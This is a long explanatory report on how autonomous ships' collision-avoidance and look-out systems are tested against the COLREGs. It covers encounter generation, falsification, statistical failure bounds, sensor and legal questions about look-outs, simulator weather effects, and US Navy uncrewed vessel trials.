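A thousand computers could finish the last row in about eleven weeks. But if each of the four targets could be a cargo ship, a sailing boat or a fishing vessel, the count would be about 81 times as large, and that still leaves out waves, currents, shoals, sensor faults and targets that break the rules. The grid is also coarse. It has no bearing between 105 and 120 degrees, although own ship's duty changes from giving way to standing on at 112.5 degrees.

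*Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that traffic situations follow a long-tailed distribution. Common ones occur in the first months or years of service, while rarer ones may take 10, 100 or even 1,000 years to appear. Sea trials and a period of operation with extra crew should reveal failures in the common situations, but they cover almost none of the rare ones. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes deciding which simulations to run, and how many, as a major obstacle for testers.

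### Fixed catalogues

The simplest way to choose test encounters is to write a list. In 1987 Imazu proposed 22 situations in which own ship meets one, two or three others, and researchers still use them because a common list makes algorithms easy to compare. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) combines them with weather that degrades the sensors and shallow water that limits where the ship can go.

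Pedersen and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the list. It fixes every ship's position, course and speed, though a small change in any of these can completely alter what the software does. In encounters with several ships, all are due at the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely in real traffic.

In the MIT thesis *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Molina (2024) drew test cases from past collisions, navigational incidents and expert knowledge, and aimed to keep them simple to carry out with real vessels. This simplicity is useful because simulated results need checking on the water, but it probably favours encounters with few ships. A list based on past collisions also reflects the mistakes of human crews, whereas software may fail in situations that people handle easily.

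DNV's researchers have published a longer list of 55 situations, each with one to three targets. They drew the situations from historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. The list is meant for quick screening. If the software fails in any situation, the developer has to change it and run the whole set again. Passing is only a minimum, since a developer who knows the 55 situations can adjust the software until it handles them.

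DNV also provides a free program that generates variations beyond the list. The user chooses a type of encounter, and the program works backwards from the meeting point to the target's starting position. For example, own ship steering north at 10 knots will be 3 miles north of its start after 18 minutes. A target steering west at 10 knots must start 3 miles east of that point to arrive at the same time, which gives the crossing described earlier. The program can also put the target anywhere inside a circle around own ship's future position, so that several targets pass at different times and distances. It rejects a case if the encounter is of the wrong type or the target's path crosses land.

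### Traffic records and generated scenes

AIS recordings contain few difficult encounters. In *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025) examined scenes that other researchers had extracted from AIS data for American waters. They counted a scene as relevant if the ships were within visible range, on a collision course, and at bearings that the encounter rules cover.

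They compared the recordings with two ways of generating scenes by computer. Rejection sampling draws positions and speeds at random and discards any that don't meet the conditions. Search-based generation starts with poor scenes and repeatedly alters and combines the best of them until one meets the conditions. They tried to generate 1,000 scenes with each method for each number of vessels, counting own ship.

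| Vessels | Recorded scenes | Relevant (recorded) | Relevant (search) | Median time (search) | Relevant (rejection) | Median time (rejection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,222 | 30.8% | 94.4% | 0.1 s | 94.6% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 72 | 0% | 86.8% | 0.33 s | 89.4% | 11.3 s |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 82.3% | 0.77 s | 84.0% | Timed out |
| 5 | 0 | – | 77.3% | 2.29 s | No scenes | Timed out |
| 6 | 0 | – | 68.1% | 7.58 s | No scenes | Timed out |

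None of the 76 recorded scenes with three or more vessels was relevant, probably because crews act early enough to keep most such encounters from developing. Testers therefore have no such encounters to replay. Rejection sampling works poorly as ships are added because each one has to satisfy all the conditions by chance. With four vessels, it succeeded in only 9.4 per cent of attempts and took about 90 minutes of computing per scene produced.

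Generated scenes also contain many of the conflicts that the treaty leaves open. In 39 per cent of the three-vessel scenes found by search, and 60 per cent of those with four, own ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. However, the conditions require that no two targets be on a collision course with each other, so a vessel could pass every generated scene without facing the earlier case of three ships converging on one point.

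A thousand scenes may also be a few situations repeated with slightly different numbers. To check for this, Frey and colleagues group scenes into classes by which vessel is crossing or overtaking which, and measure coverage as the number of classes tested divided by the number possible. Coverage fell for both methods as the number of vessels grew. The obvious remedy is to start with the classes, using a program that lists them, turns each into geometric conditions and searches for ship positions that fit. Frey and colleagues report that this produces a varied set of high-risk scenes within a few minutes, even for six vessels.

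Frey and colleagues also used the classes to identify what they consider a missing rule. A small, fast ship and a large, slow one can be on a collision course while each has the other on its port side, so the crossing rule requires neither to give way. This happens because a large ship takes up room, whereas two points in the same position would pass port to port. The researchers count ships as head-on only within 5 degrees of the bow, and a wider limit would cover some of these cases.

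Other researchers are trying to derive dangerous encounters from ordinary vessel tracks. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) uses generative AI, because few existing methods can produce many different dangerous encounters that still resemble real traffic.

### Using earlier results to pick the next test

All these methods choose encounters without regard to how the vessel performs. Torben and colleagues (2023) instead let each result influence the next test. They measure robustness, the margin by which a track meets or breaks a formula. They then use a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to predict that margin for cases that haven't been simulated. Each prediction comes with a range of uncertainty, which widens with distance from the cases already simulated.

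Suppose a target crosses from starboard and the tester varies only its bearing. The model starts with an expected margin of 0.4 miles, a standard deviation of 0.3 miles, and a correlation of 0.61 between cases 20 degrees apart. Simulations at 20, 60 and 100 degrees then give margins of +0.6, +0.1 and +0.5 miles. The model's predictions for some of the untested bearings are below.

| Bearing | Predicted margin (miles) | Range, two standard deviations either side |
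|---|---|---|
| 30° | +0.50 | +0.25 to +0.76 |
| 40° | +0.34 | −0.02 to +0.69 |
| 50° | +0.17 | −0.07 to +0.42 |
| 70° | +0.15 | −0.10 to +0.40 |
| 80° | +0.28 | −0.08 to +0.63 |
| 90° | +0.42 | +0.16 to +0.67 |

The range at 70 degrees extends lowest, so the program simulates that case next. If the margin is negative, the program has found a violation. If not, it updates the model, which shrinks the ranges around 70 degrees, and picks another case. Torben and colleagues stop when they find a violation or when the model gives a high enough probability that the margin is positive across the whole range of cases. The program spends little time at 30 degrees, where the vessel is almost certainly safe, whereas a grid would spend as much time there as anywhere else.

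This confidence depends on the assumption that similar encounters have similar margins. The assumption often fails for collision-avoidance software, which switches from one behaviour to another at a threshold. If a vessel misclassified targets between 12 and 14 degrees off the bow, good results at 5 and 20 degrees would lead the model to predict a wide margin in between. Testers can reduce this risk by placing extra tests on both sides of every angle and distance at which a duty changes. Each added variable also increases the number of simulations needed, so the method suits encounters described by a few variables better than traffic in a busy strait.

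### Searching for violations

In falsification, the tester looks only for encounters in which the vessel breaks a rule, without trying to cover all possible encounters. Torben and colleagues tested finished controllers this way. Müller and colleagues also fed the violations back into training.

Their program controls the other ship's acceleration and rate of turn. It simulates the encounter, calculates the robustness and adjusts both controls to lower the robustness. At first the rule may not apply at all, so the program looks for movements that lead to an encounter in which own ship has to give way. Once the rule applies, the program looks for movements that make own ship break the rule. The other ship must follow the rules itself, so any violation is own ship's fault.

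*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a broader method. It searches three-vessel traffic for any combination of tracks in which own ship hits at least one of the others. This can expose a failure that no formula describes, but someone then has to work out whether own ship could have avoided the collision.

Müller and colleagues added each new encounter to a pool, discarded the oldest, and trained the controller on encounters drawn from the pool. They tried three search methods, trained each type of controller ten times, and tested the trained controllers on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the falsification pools.

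| | Trained on random encounters | Trained with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Complied when the rule applied, random encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Complied when the rule applied, falsification encounters | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Reached its goal, random encounters | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

Training with falsification halved the failures in random encounters, but the controllers also reached their goals much less often, which a test that reported only compliance would not show. The gain on the falsification encounters may be overstated, because those encounters came from the pools on which these controllers had trained.

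Müller and colleagues limited encounters to two ships because, with more, it is easy to construct an encounter in which own ship must break some rule. Where such conflicts are possible, an automatic search will find many of them, and the tester then has to separate them from real defects, for example with the audit of forced violations that Lercher and colleagues proposed.

### What a clean record proves

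Suppose a vessel passes *n* encounters in a row. If it fails each encounter with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate is therefore probably no higher than 3 in 10,000. A ship with ten encounters a day could still fail about once a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean runs.

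A single failure in 10,000 runs raises the bound to 4.7 in 10,000. If the developer then fixes the fault, the old runs no longer count in full, because they tested different software. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the effect of an update on the whole system is hard to predict, and current regulations do not explicitly require new software tests after an update. The tester can repeat the old encounters to check that nothing has got worse, but needs a fresh sample to calculate a new bound.

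The number of runs can also exaggerate the amount of testing. The rule applied in only 21 per cent of encounters for Müller and colleagues' conventionally trained controller. At that rate, 10,000 clean runs include only about 2,100 that tested the rule, and the bound for those is 14 in 10,000. Ten thousand repetitions of one crossing with slightly different waves would provide even less evidence about other crossings.

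The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic the tester sampled. The same controller complied more than twice as often in random encounters as in falsification ones, so it has no single failure rate. Suppose a tester drew 10,000 encounters with the mix of vessel numbers that Frey and colleagues found in the AIS scenes. About 218 would involve three vessels and 12 would involve four. If the vessel under test passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent in three-vessel encounters and 22 per cent in four-vessel ones. An owner who moved the ship to a crowded strait could not rely on the overall figure of 0.03 per cent. Testers should therefore give a separate bound for each class of encounter and draw extra samples of the rare, dangerous ones. They can still estimate an overall failure rate by weighting each class's rate by how often that class occurs where the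 ship will sail.

The formula does not apply to a program that chooses each test based on earlier results, because its encounters are neither independent nor representative of any traffic. If the program finds 50 violations in 1,000 runs, the vessel's failure rate at sea is probably well below 5 per cent, because the program selects encounters likely to cause violations. If it finds none, that may be better evidence than 1,000 random passes, but the formula cannot show how much better. The search may have concentrated on a narrow range of encounters and missed a failure outside it.

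An adaptive search that finds no failures therefore needs other support. With a Gaussian process, the tester can argue that the predicted margin is safely positive everywhere, provided that the smoothness assumption holds. With classes of encounter, the tester can show that the search reached every class. The tester can also put known faults into a copy of the software and count how many the search finds. If it misses half of them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. The most straightforward approach is to use adaptive search during development, then freeze the software and run a large random sample independent of the search. Only the random sample gives a 3/*n* bound.

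Automatic searches also find only what the oracle measures, so Vasanthan and colleagues want human testers to check individual results and try encounters based on accident reports, known weaknesses and their own experience. Some encounters have to be repeated at sea because none of these methods can reveal a failure that the simulator does not reproduce.

### How safe is "as safe as a conventional ship"?

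The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate a regulator will accept. If crews broke a rule in one encounter in 100, 300 clean runs would be enough to show that software did no worse. If they broke one in every 10,000 encounters, it would take 30,000 clean runs.

The usual standard is equivalence, which means that an alternative design must be at least as safe as a conventional one. IMO guidance from 2013, cited by Vasanthan and colleagues, requires this, and several classification societies apply the same principle to autonomous ships. Pedersen and colleagues write that turning this expectation into tangible requirements "is not straight forward", and Heistand and Payne set no threshold score at which a USV is safe to operate.

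Most of the evidence on human crews comes from accidents. Ugurlu and Cicek (2022), in *Analysis and assessment of ship collision accidents using Fault Tree*, analysed reports of 513 collisions since the COLREGs came into effect in 1977. They found that breaking the rules was the most important contributing factor and that 94.7 per cent of the collisions were related to human error, mainly errors of manoeuvring and perception. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar range of 89 to 96 per cent.

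These figures do not show how often crews break the rules, because the study covers only voyages that ended in a collision. It leaves out encounters in which a crew broke a rule and nothing happened, and those in which a crew prevented an accident. Suppose that 90 per cent of collisions involved a violation. The accident reports would look the same whether crews broke a rule in half of all encounters or in only 5 per cent, but a violation would make a collision 9 times as likely in the first case and about 170 times as likely in the second.

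Hindsight also inflates the share of collisions attributed to violations because, as Porathe observed, Rule 2 is so open-ended that an investigator can nearly always find some breach after a collision. The 94.7 per cent figure does not mean that software would prevent that share of collisions. Software would remove some human errors but add its own, and crews would no longer step in to prevent accidents as they do now. Crews on other ships may also react differently to a vessel that behaves in unfamiliar ways, so a comparison based only on the autonomous ship's own errors could miss part of the risk.

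A fair baseline would put people and software through the same encounters and judge both with the same oracle. AIS records can supply many ordinary encounters but few hard ones, and they do not show what the crew could see or had agreed by radio. A simulator trial with certified ship handlers, as Heistand and Payne propose, can include hard cases but is slow and expensive. If crews broke a rule in 5 of 100 simulated encounters, their true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. Showing that software was no worse than the lower rate would take about 190 runs without a violation, while the higher rate would take about 27. For common encounters, the number of human trials would limit the comparison more than the number of software runs.

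The regulator must also decide which crews to compare the software with. A competent crew that keeps to the rules is a better benchmark than the average over all ships, which includes tired and poorly trained officers whose performance nobody would accept as the standard for a new bridge officer. The regulator should also compare each class of encounter separately, because software that does better than people in thousands of simple crossings could match their overall average while failing regularly in fog or among fishing boats. Any weakness in the software would be present on every ship that uses it, whereas crews on different ships make different mistakes. A regulator therefore has good reason to require a lower rate of serious failures from software than from an individual crew.

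## Can sensors keep a proper look-out, and how is that tested?

Most of the simulations described so far give the software the other ship's exact position, course and speed. At sea, the software has to work these out from radar, cameras, microphones and AIS broadcasts. Lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can keep the look-out "by sight and hearing" that Rule 5 requires.

### Does the look-out have to be a person?

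US authorities take the strictest position. According to MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022), when Congress enacted the inland rules, it explained that it did not intend electronic observations, such as radar, to replace visual ones. American courts have also held that two vessels are "in sight of one another" only when seen by the human eye, and the overtaking, head-on and crossing rules apply only to vessels in sight of one another.

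An article from the U.S. Naval Institute extends this reasoning to look-outs. It accepts that Rule 5 does not plainly require anyone on board, but argues that mariners and courts have always taken a look-out to be a trained person on the ship. It cites the textbook *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road*, in which cameras and sound amplifiers supplement that person but do not replace them. It also relies on four court decisions from 1872 to 2011, but all four concerned crewed ships, so no judge had to decide whether cameras and software could do the job as well.

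Most legal authors think that sensors could keep a proper look-out, according to *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels* (Margat and Stadermann, 2024). Some would amend Rule 5 first, while others think its present wording is loose enough, since the treaty does not define "sight and hearing". The duty also falls on "every vessel", not on a master or crew. MySailing's *COLREGS* makes the same point, but adds that people have always understood seeing and hearing as human senses. It also objects that the 1960 regulations made the master and crew answerable for a neglected look-out, and infers that the duty is still theirs. But that concerns who is to blame for a poor look-out, not which instruments they may use. CHIRP, a British scheme for reporting incidents in confidence, holds that a remote operator must keep a proper look-out under Rule 5, which assumes that someone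 ashore can.

IMO's MASS Code similarly lets remote operators keep a safe watch without being on board. The navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", but the Code sets no detection ranges. The Code also requires compliance with the COLREGs, and because it is voluntary, it cannot amend that treaty. In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard told its officers to ask operators of uncrewed civilian vessels how they will comply, "especially for lookout". Coast Guard headquarters must help decide on any plan to move an inspected ship's watchkeepers off the bridge.

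The reading based on "every vessel" seems closer to the text, but an American operator could not yet count on a court to adopt it. The U.S. Naval Institute article warns that a vessel without a proper look-out would probably share the blame for a collision unless its owner could prove that the lapse made no difference. It adds that China in 2016 and Iran in 2022 said they had seized uncrewed American craft to protect the safety of navigation. The article also argues that satellite links are too unreliable for a look-out "at all times". This is a good objection to a remote look-out but a weaker one to onboard software, which can keep operating when the link fails.

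### When only one ship can see the other

Under Rule 3, two vessels are in sight of one another only if one "can be observed visually from the other". Read literally, an observer on one vessel is enough, so if the officer on a cargo ship can see a USV, the ordinary give-way and stand-on duties bind both vessels, whatever sensors the USV carries.

The rules are harder to apply when both vessels are uncrewed. If only human sight counts, the two are never in sight of each other, even at noon in clear weather, so neither has to give way under Rules 11 to 18. Rule 19 would not apply either, because it covers only vessels in or near restricted visibility. An older version of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 369*, British guidance for ships' officers, avoids this gap by applying Rule 19 whenever an officer cannot see the other vessel, whatever the weather. A simpler test is whether a person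 on deck could have seen the other vessel.

The sensors' condition can also put two ships under different rules. The Nautical Institute's *Dealing with restricted visibility* describes a remotely operated vessel whose cameras have all failed, so it sounds a fog signal and follows Rule 19 even though the weather is clear and other crews can see it. Suppose this happens to the target ship in the earlier crossing. The officer on own ship expects the target to hold its course and speed, and turns 60 degrees to starboard after six minutes to pass behind it. If the target stops at that moment, as a vessel in fog might, the closest distance falls from 1.41 miles to 0.73. The fog signal helps only if the officer hears it and works out why a ship is sounding one in clear weather.

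Sensors that see better than the eye create the opposite problem. The maritime lawyer Philip Roche suggests that thermal cameras might have detected the tanker *Alexandra 1* before the master of the *Ever Smart* saw it. Such a camera helps with the look-out, but it may also detect a ship through mist that would hide it from the eye. If the software then treats the two ships as in sight of one another, it may keep its own vessel on course when Rule 19 requires both ships to act.

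The software must estimate separately where the other ship is and whether a person could see it. Current guidance from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency recommends that ships set a range below which visibility counts as restricted, and that officers who believe visibility is restricted but have no target to judge by assume that it is. A tester can compare the software's estimate of visibility with an independent measurement.

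### What a look-out test measures

Margat and Stadermann report that the classification society DNV requires a look-out system to see all round the vessel and recognise the lights, shapes and sound signals in the COLREGs. The system must also detect ships, buoys and lighthouses in any direction while the vessel pitches and rolls. Bureau Veritas, another classification society, expects sensors to find a life raft or a person in the water at several hundred metres.

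A vessel must detect a target early enough to track it, choose a turn and make the turn in time. In the crossing, a 60-degree turn made two miles from the target leaves a CPA of one mile. The ships close at 14.1 knots, so if the software takes three minutes to track the target and choose a turn, they cover another 0.7 miles. Own ship must then detect the target at 2.7 miles, or farther away if the target is faster.

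A tester measures how often the system achieves that range and how often it misses the object altogether. An average over all objects is of little use, because large steel ships are easy to detect. He points out that wooden fishing boats return weak radar echoes, radar has blind zones, and waves, rain and snow interfere with it. The tester therefore needs to separate the results by type of object, sea state and light. Five types of object, three sea states and three levels of light make 45 combinations. By the earlier 3/*n* bound, showing that the system misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 approaches without a miss for each combination, or 13,500 in total.

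The tester has to count separate approaches, not camera frames. At 30 frames per second, a camera records the same buoy 1,800 times a minute, and spray that hides it in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The tester should also count objects that are not on a collision course. He notes that officers also watch ships that pose no risk, since one of them may turn for a third vessel and become a danger.

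Making a detector more sensitive helps it find more small boats, but also makes it report more wave crests as boats. A stand-on vessel that swerves for a wave may confuse the ship giving way to it. The tester should therefore report misses and false alarms per hour at the same sensitivity setting, because a developer can improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

At night, the system must also recognise what it detects. Red and green sidelights imply different courses and often different duties. Some buoys mark a preferred channel with two flashes followed by one, so software that samples a light too briefly may mistake one buoy for several unrelated lights. The vessel's rolling makes this harder because it moves the light around the image. Margat and Stadermann suggest checking each light against AIS and charts, which can confirm a charted buoy but not a small boat without AIS.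 A good test would film known lights from a moving vessel over several complete flashing cycles, with shore lights in the background.

Microphone tests need to cover direction as well as recognition, because a vessel must slow down for a fog signal from ahead but not for one from astern. Microphones also have to pick out a whistle from wind and engine noise. One short blast means a ship is turning to starboard, so missing it could leave the software relying on an outdated course. According to MarineLink, US courts have blamed ships for failing to answer the radio, and nobody yet knows whether speech recognition would satisfy the courts. Norris (2018), in *Eyes and ears*, thinks the emphasis on sight and hearing suits even fully autonomous navigation. That is a reason to test both rather than rely on radar and AIS.

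If a remote operator keeps the look-out, the test must also cover the data link. Margat and Stadermann assume cameras with over 100 megapixels and 30 frames per second, to distinguish objects 5 kilometres away. If the image covers the full horizon and 30 degrees vertically, each pixel spans about 0.9 metres at that distance, so a 10-metre fishing boat is only 11 pixels long. Margat and Stadermann put the data rate at about 150 megabits per second, more than they thought any satellite link could carry in 2024. DNV also doubts that continuous video is practical for a whole voyage, though it may be for docking. An operator who gets compressed video should take the detection test with video compressed in the same way.

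### How a bearing error can hide a collision

A system can detect a ship in good time and still misjudge where it is going. Radar measures distance and bearing, and a simple tracker estimates the target's motion from two such fixes. If the true bearing is constant but the second fix has an error of ε degrees, the predicted passing distance is

CPA = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × sin ε / *s*

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two measured distances and *s* is how far the target seems to have moved, relative to own ship, between the fixes.

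In the crossing, the ships start 4.24 miles apart and will collide. The table shows the passing distance that the tracker would predict if the first fix were exact and only the second bearing wrong.

| Time between fixes | Distance at second fix | Predicted CPA, 0.5° error | Predicted CPA, 1° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.01 miles | 0.62 miles | 1.20 miles |
| 3 minutes | 3.54 miles | 0.18 miles | 0.37 miles |
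| 6 minutes | 2.83 miles | 0.07 miles | 0.15 miles |

After one minute, an error of half a degree is enough to make a system miss the collision if it reacts to a predicted CPA below half a mile. If the tracker reads 046 degrees instead of 045, it predicts that the target will pass safely behind. Waiting improves the estimate but uses up the distance that own ship needs for an early turn. Real trackers combine many fixes, which reduces random errors, but with heavy smoothing they take longer to detect that the target has turned.

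If the error is constant, as when a misaligned radar reads every bearing one degree too high, the whole picture rotates and the predicted CPA is still zero. But a constant error can push a target across the boundary between head-on and crossing, or between crossing and overtaking, which changes the vessel's duty. Testers therefore need separate figures for constant and random errors. They can get these by putting an accurate satellite receiver on the target boat and comparing its recorded track with the one own ship calculated.

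### Bad weather in the simulator

Noisy data can make the predicted CPA cross the planner's threshold repeatedly, so the planner may start, cancel and restart its manoeuvre. With perfect data, the prediction falls below the threshold once and the planner then turns, so even thousands of successful simulations with exact positions do not show how it would handle noise.

*A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* describes a simulator that adds such errors, built by researchers at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society. The user sets the severity of rain, fog and waves on scales from 0 to 10. The simulator calculates how much rain and fog weaken the radar echo and estimates the resulting errors in range and speed. It then adds random errors of that size to the target's true position and velocity.

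The researchers tested an autonomous 175-metre container ship in a model of the Port of Los Angeles, with one ship crossing and another meeting it head-on, all at 10 metres per second (19.4 knots). In ideal weather, its estimates of the other ships' position and velocity were off by about 0.1 metres and 0.02 metres per second. In severe weather, the position error reached about 60 metres and the velocity error about 15 metres per second, which is more than the ships' actual speed. Both errors shrank as the ships drew closer.

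| Weather | Rain per hour | Wave height | Closest distance, crossing ship | Closest distance, head-on ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 mm | 0.5 m | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | 50 mm | 1 m | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | 100 mm | 1.5 m | 610 m | 1,137 m |

In the severe-weather run, the software triggered avoiding action four times within the first 30 seconds, while the ships were still outside the zone in which it was meant to react. Its largest change of heading was 55 degrees, compared with 31.5 in ideal weather. A score based on passing distance would rate the severe-weather run best, but the researchers attribute the extra room to sensor error, not planning, and warn that such manoeuvres could be dangerous in heavy traffic. A more powerful radar cut the passing distance in the severe-weather head-on encounter to 771 metres, which supports their explanation.

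A weaker radar gave 1,089 metres, slightly less than the standard one. The difference may be due to chance, since the published results give a single value for each condition. Repeated runs would show how much the distances vary.

The simulated radar may also make the test too easy. By the paper's formula, an error of 60 metres implies an echo more than ten times weaker than the background noise, even if 60 metres represents three standard deviations. A real radar would probably lose such a target much of the time, not just report it in the wrong place. Software that copes with a target whose reported position jumps around may still fail when the target disappears.

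A planner can allow for known errors by keeping further away. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026), a companion project, describes a planner that rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision, then widens the forbidden range by the largest expected errors in the target's position and velocity. In two simulated encounters near shoals, own ship's closest approaches were 552 and 597 metres.

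This approach can be too restrictive when the errors are large. If the planner allowed for the full 15 metres per second in a head-on encounter, it would forbid every velocity available to a ship with a top speed of 10 metres per second. The published planner stops the ship when no velocity is permitted, which here would leave it in the path of the oncoming vessel.

Vessels have even less room in confined water. Patil and colleagues simplify the calculation by covering each irregular shoal with circles. In their examples, the circles also closed off water outside the shoal, equal to 23 to 33 per cent of the shoal's area. In a narrow channel, that could block the only proper turn to starboard. The larger simulator includes depth data for the ports of Houston and Los Angeles, but its published comparisons vary only the weather and the radar, so they do not show how much shallow water affects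 performance.

### From a simulator to a 17-ton boat

Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, trained a controller entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real 17-ton USV without further training. The controller chooses among 18 headings, and a filter removes any that would soon lead to a collision. The controller also receives a record of recent observations, from which it can learn how the boat responds to commands and to the current. During training, the researchers varied the current at random and added small errors to the sensor readings and commands so that the controller would not depend on the simulator being exact.

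They first compared it with three other controllers on two simulated maps, each 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles.

| Controller | Reached goal, coastline | Reached goal, port |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learned, with rewards for following the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Learned, with rewards for avoiding collision courses | 77% | 47% |
| Collision-course calculation, no learning | 70% | 67% |

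The percentages are consistent with 30 runs per controller on each map. If so, Sim2Sea succeeded 28 times on the coastline and the controller rewarded for following the rules 25 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

At sea, the boat travelled at 10 knots and could change its heading once a second, with an operator in the cabin ready to take over. The full controller steered smoothly and had no collisions. A version trained without the random variations weaved from side to side, and one without the record of recent observations steered erratically and had collisions. Both weaknesses came from the boat's real motion, which is a good reason to test on the water. But Cui and colleagues published only example tracks from the sea trials and no success rate, so the trials show that the transfer can work but not how often it does.

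The trials tested steering much more than look-out. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the software's map, so the controller always knew exactly where they were. The only real ships the software took into account were those broadcasting their positions by AIS. Detecting a wooden fishing boat with no AIS would have been a much harder test.

The trials also do not show compliance with the COLREGs. The reward covers progress, time, collisions and getting too close to obstacles, and Cui and colleagues report no measure of compliance. The filter would allow a turn to port across another ship's bow as long as no collision was imminent.

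Neither the Texas A&M simulator nor the Sim2Sea trials tested a real boat that has to find real obstacles with imperfect sensors. Testers could start by recording radar, camera and sound data at sea while boats with accurate satellite receivers pass at known distances, then replaying the recordings to the software ashore. They could then add the misses, false alarms and tracking errors found in the recordings to the simulator, and repeat some of the simulated encounters on the water. If the software turned at three miles in the simulator but at one and a half in the same encounter at sea, they would have to correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

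## How has the US Navy tested its uncrewed vessels against the rules?

American defence agencies have operated self-steering vessels at sea since at least 2014. In September 2026 the Navy announced an order for 30 medium-sized USVs after trials that assessed, among other things, how well the vessels followed the COLREGs. The agencies have published much more about how far and how long their vessels sailed than about what the vessels did when they met another ship.

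### The law for a naval vessel without a crew

Naval vessels have the same steering duties as merchant ships, and Rule 1's allowance for special construction covers only lights, shapes and sound equipment. The American statute that implements the treaty lets the Secretary of the Navy decide when Navy vessels may use this allowance. The Secretary could approve a light in a nonstandard position on a low USV without a mast, but could not release the vessel from its duty to give way.

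All this assumes that a USV is a "vessel". Legal scholars still debate this, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, an article from the Naval Postgraduate School. An article from CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, argues that a craft can be a ship without a crew, and cites IMO's work on autonomous ships as a sign that many states agree. This seems right for the COLREGs, since Rule 3 defines a vessel by its capacity for transport. A USV that carries 36-tonne containers clearly fits that definition, but a small drifting sensor platform might not.

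A USV may not qualify as a warship unless its remote operators count as crew, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under military discipline. Warship status could affect the vessel's immunity from other states' authority, but not its duties when crossing another vessel's path.

The MASS Code excludes warships, so the Navy does not have to follow the Code's approval process. It writes the requirement, runs the test and judges the result itself. Gassler and Trinque (2026), the Navy's acquisition executive for robotic systems and its director of surface warfare, told a Senate subcommittee that a company becomes eligible for production contracts by completing a demonstration at sea. Neither their testimony nor the Navy's 2025 request for designs names an official who certifies that steering software complies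 with the COLREGs. In practice, the acquisition office decides whether a vessel has passed and treats a pass as compliance.

That office also has a deadline to meet, which is a reason to have someone else check its judgement. Responsibilities within the Navy have been unclear too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed more than 200 defence officials for *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). Some said that a lack of formal responsibilities for these systems caused inefficiency and confusion. GAO made that finding in March 2025, and the Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying robotic systems.

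The Navy may also hire vessels that contractors own and operate. A court might treat such a vessel as civilian, and the Coast Guard could then ask the operator how the vessel keeps a look-out.

### The 32-foot surrogate boat

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, sponsored the best-documented early tests. Its Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel programme (ACTUV) aimed to build an uncrewed ship that could follow a submarine. While a shipyard in Oregon built the full-size vessel, the contractor Leidos installed the software and sensors planned for it on a 32-foot work boat.

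Leidos (2014) reported that by November 2014 it had completed about 26,000 simulation runs and 42 days at sea, which included 101 scenarios. The COLREGs tests, both simulated and real, involved one other vessel in meeting, crossing, overtaking and transit situations. The software changed the boat's course and speed to stay more than 1 kilometre from the other vessel.

That stand-off distance is the only pass criterion Leidos published. The table applies it to the earlier crossing, in which two ships at 10 knots would collide after 18 minutes.

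| Own ship's turn | Closest distance | Outside 1 km? | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to starboard after 6 minutes | 2.6 km | Yes | Early, passes astern |
| 60° to port after 6 minutes | 2.6 km | Yes | Crosses ahead |
| 60° to starboard after 13 minutes | 1.1 km | Yes | Late |
| 60° to starboard after 15 minutes | 0.7 km | No | Very late |

Only the last of the three poor manoeuvres would fail the criterion. Leidos may well have checked the direction and timing of turns too, but it did not publish how. The one-kilometre stand-off could also conflict with Rule 17. If the other vessel had to give way and was slow to do so, the boat would have to change course to stay a kilometre away, perhaps before the rule allowed it to. Leidos did not report separate results for encounters in which the boat had to stand on and those in which it had to give way.

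The company also did not report a failure rate for the 26,000 simulations or the 101 scenarios. Even if all 101 were independent and free of failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent under the 3/*n* bound, or about 12 per cent for a type of encounter that made up a quarter of them. The company published no comparison of simulated and real tracks from the same encounters, which would have shown how far to trust the simulator.

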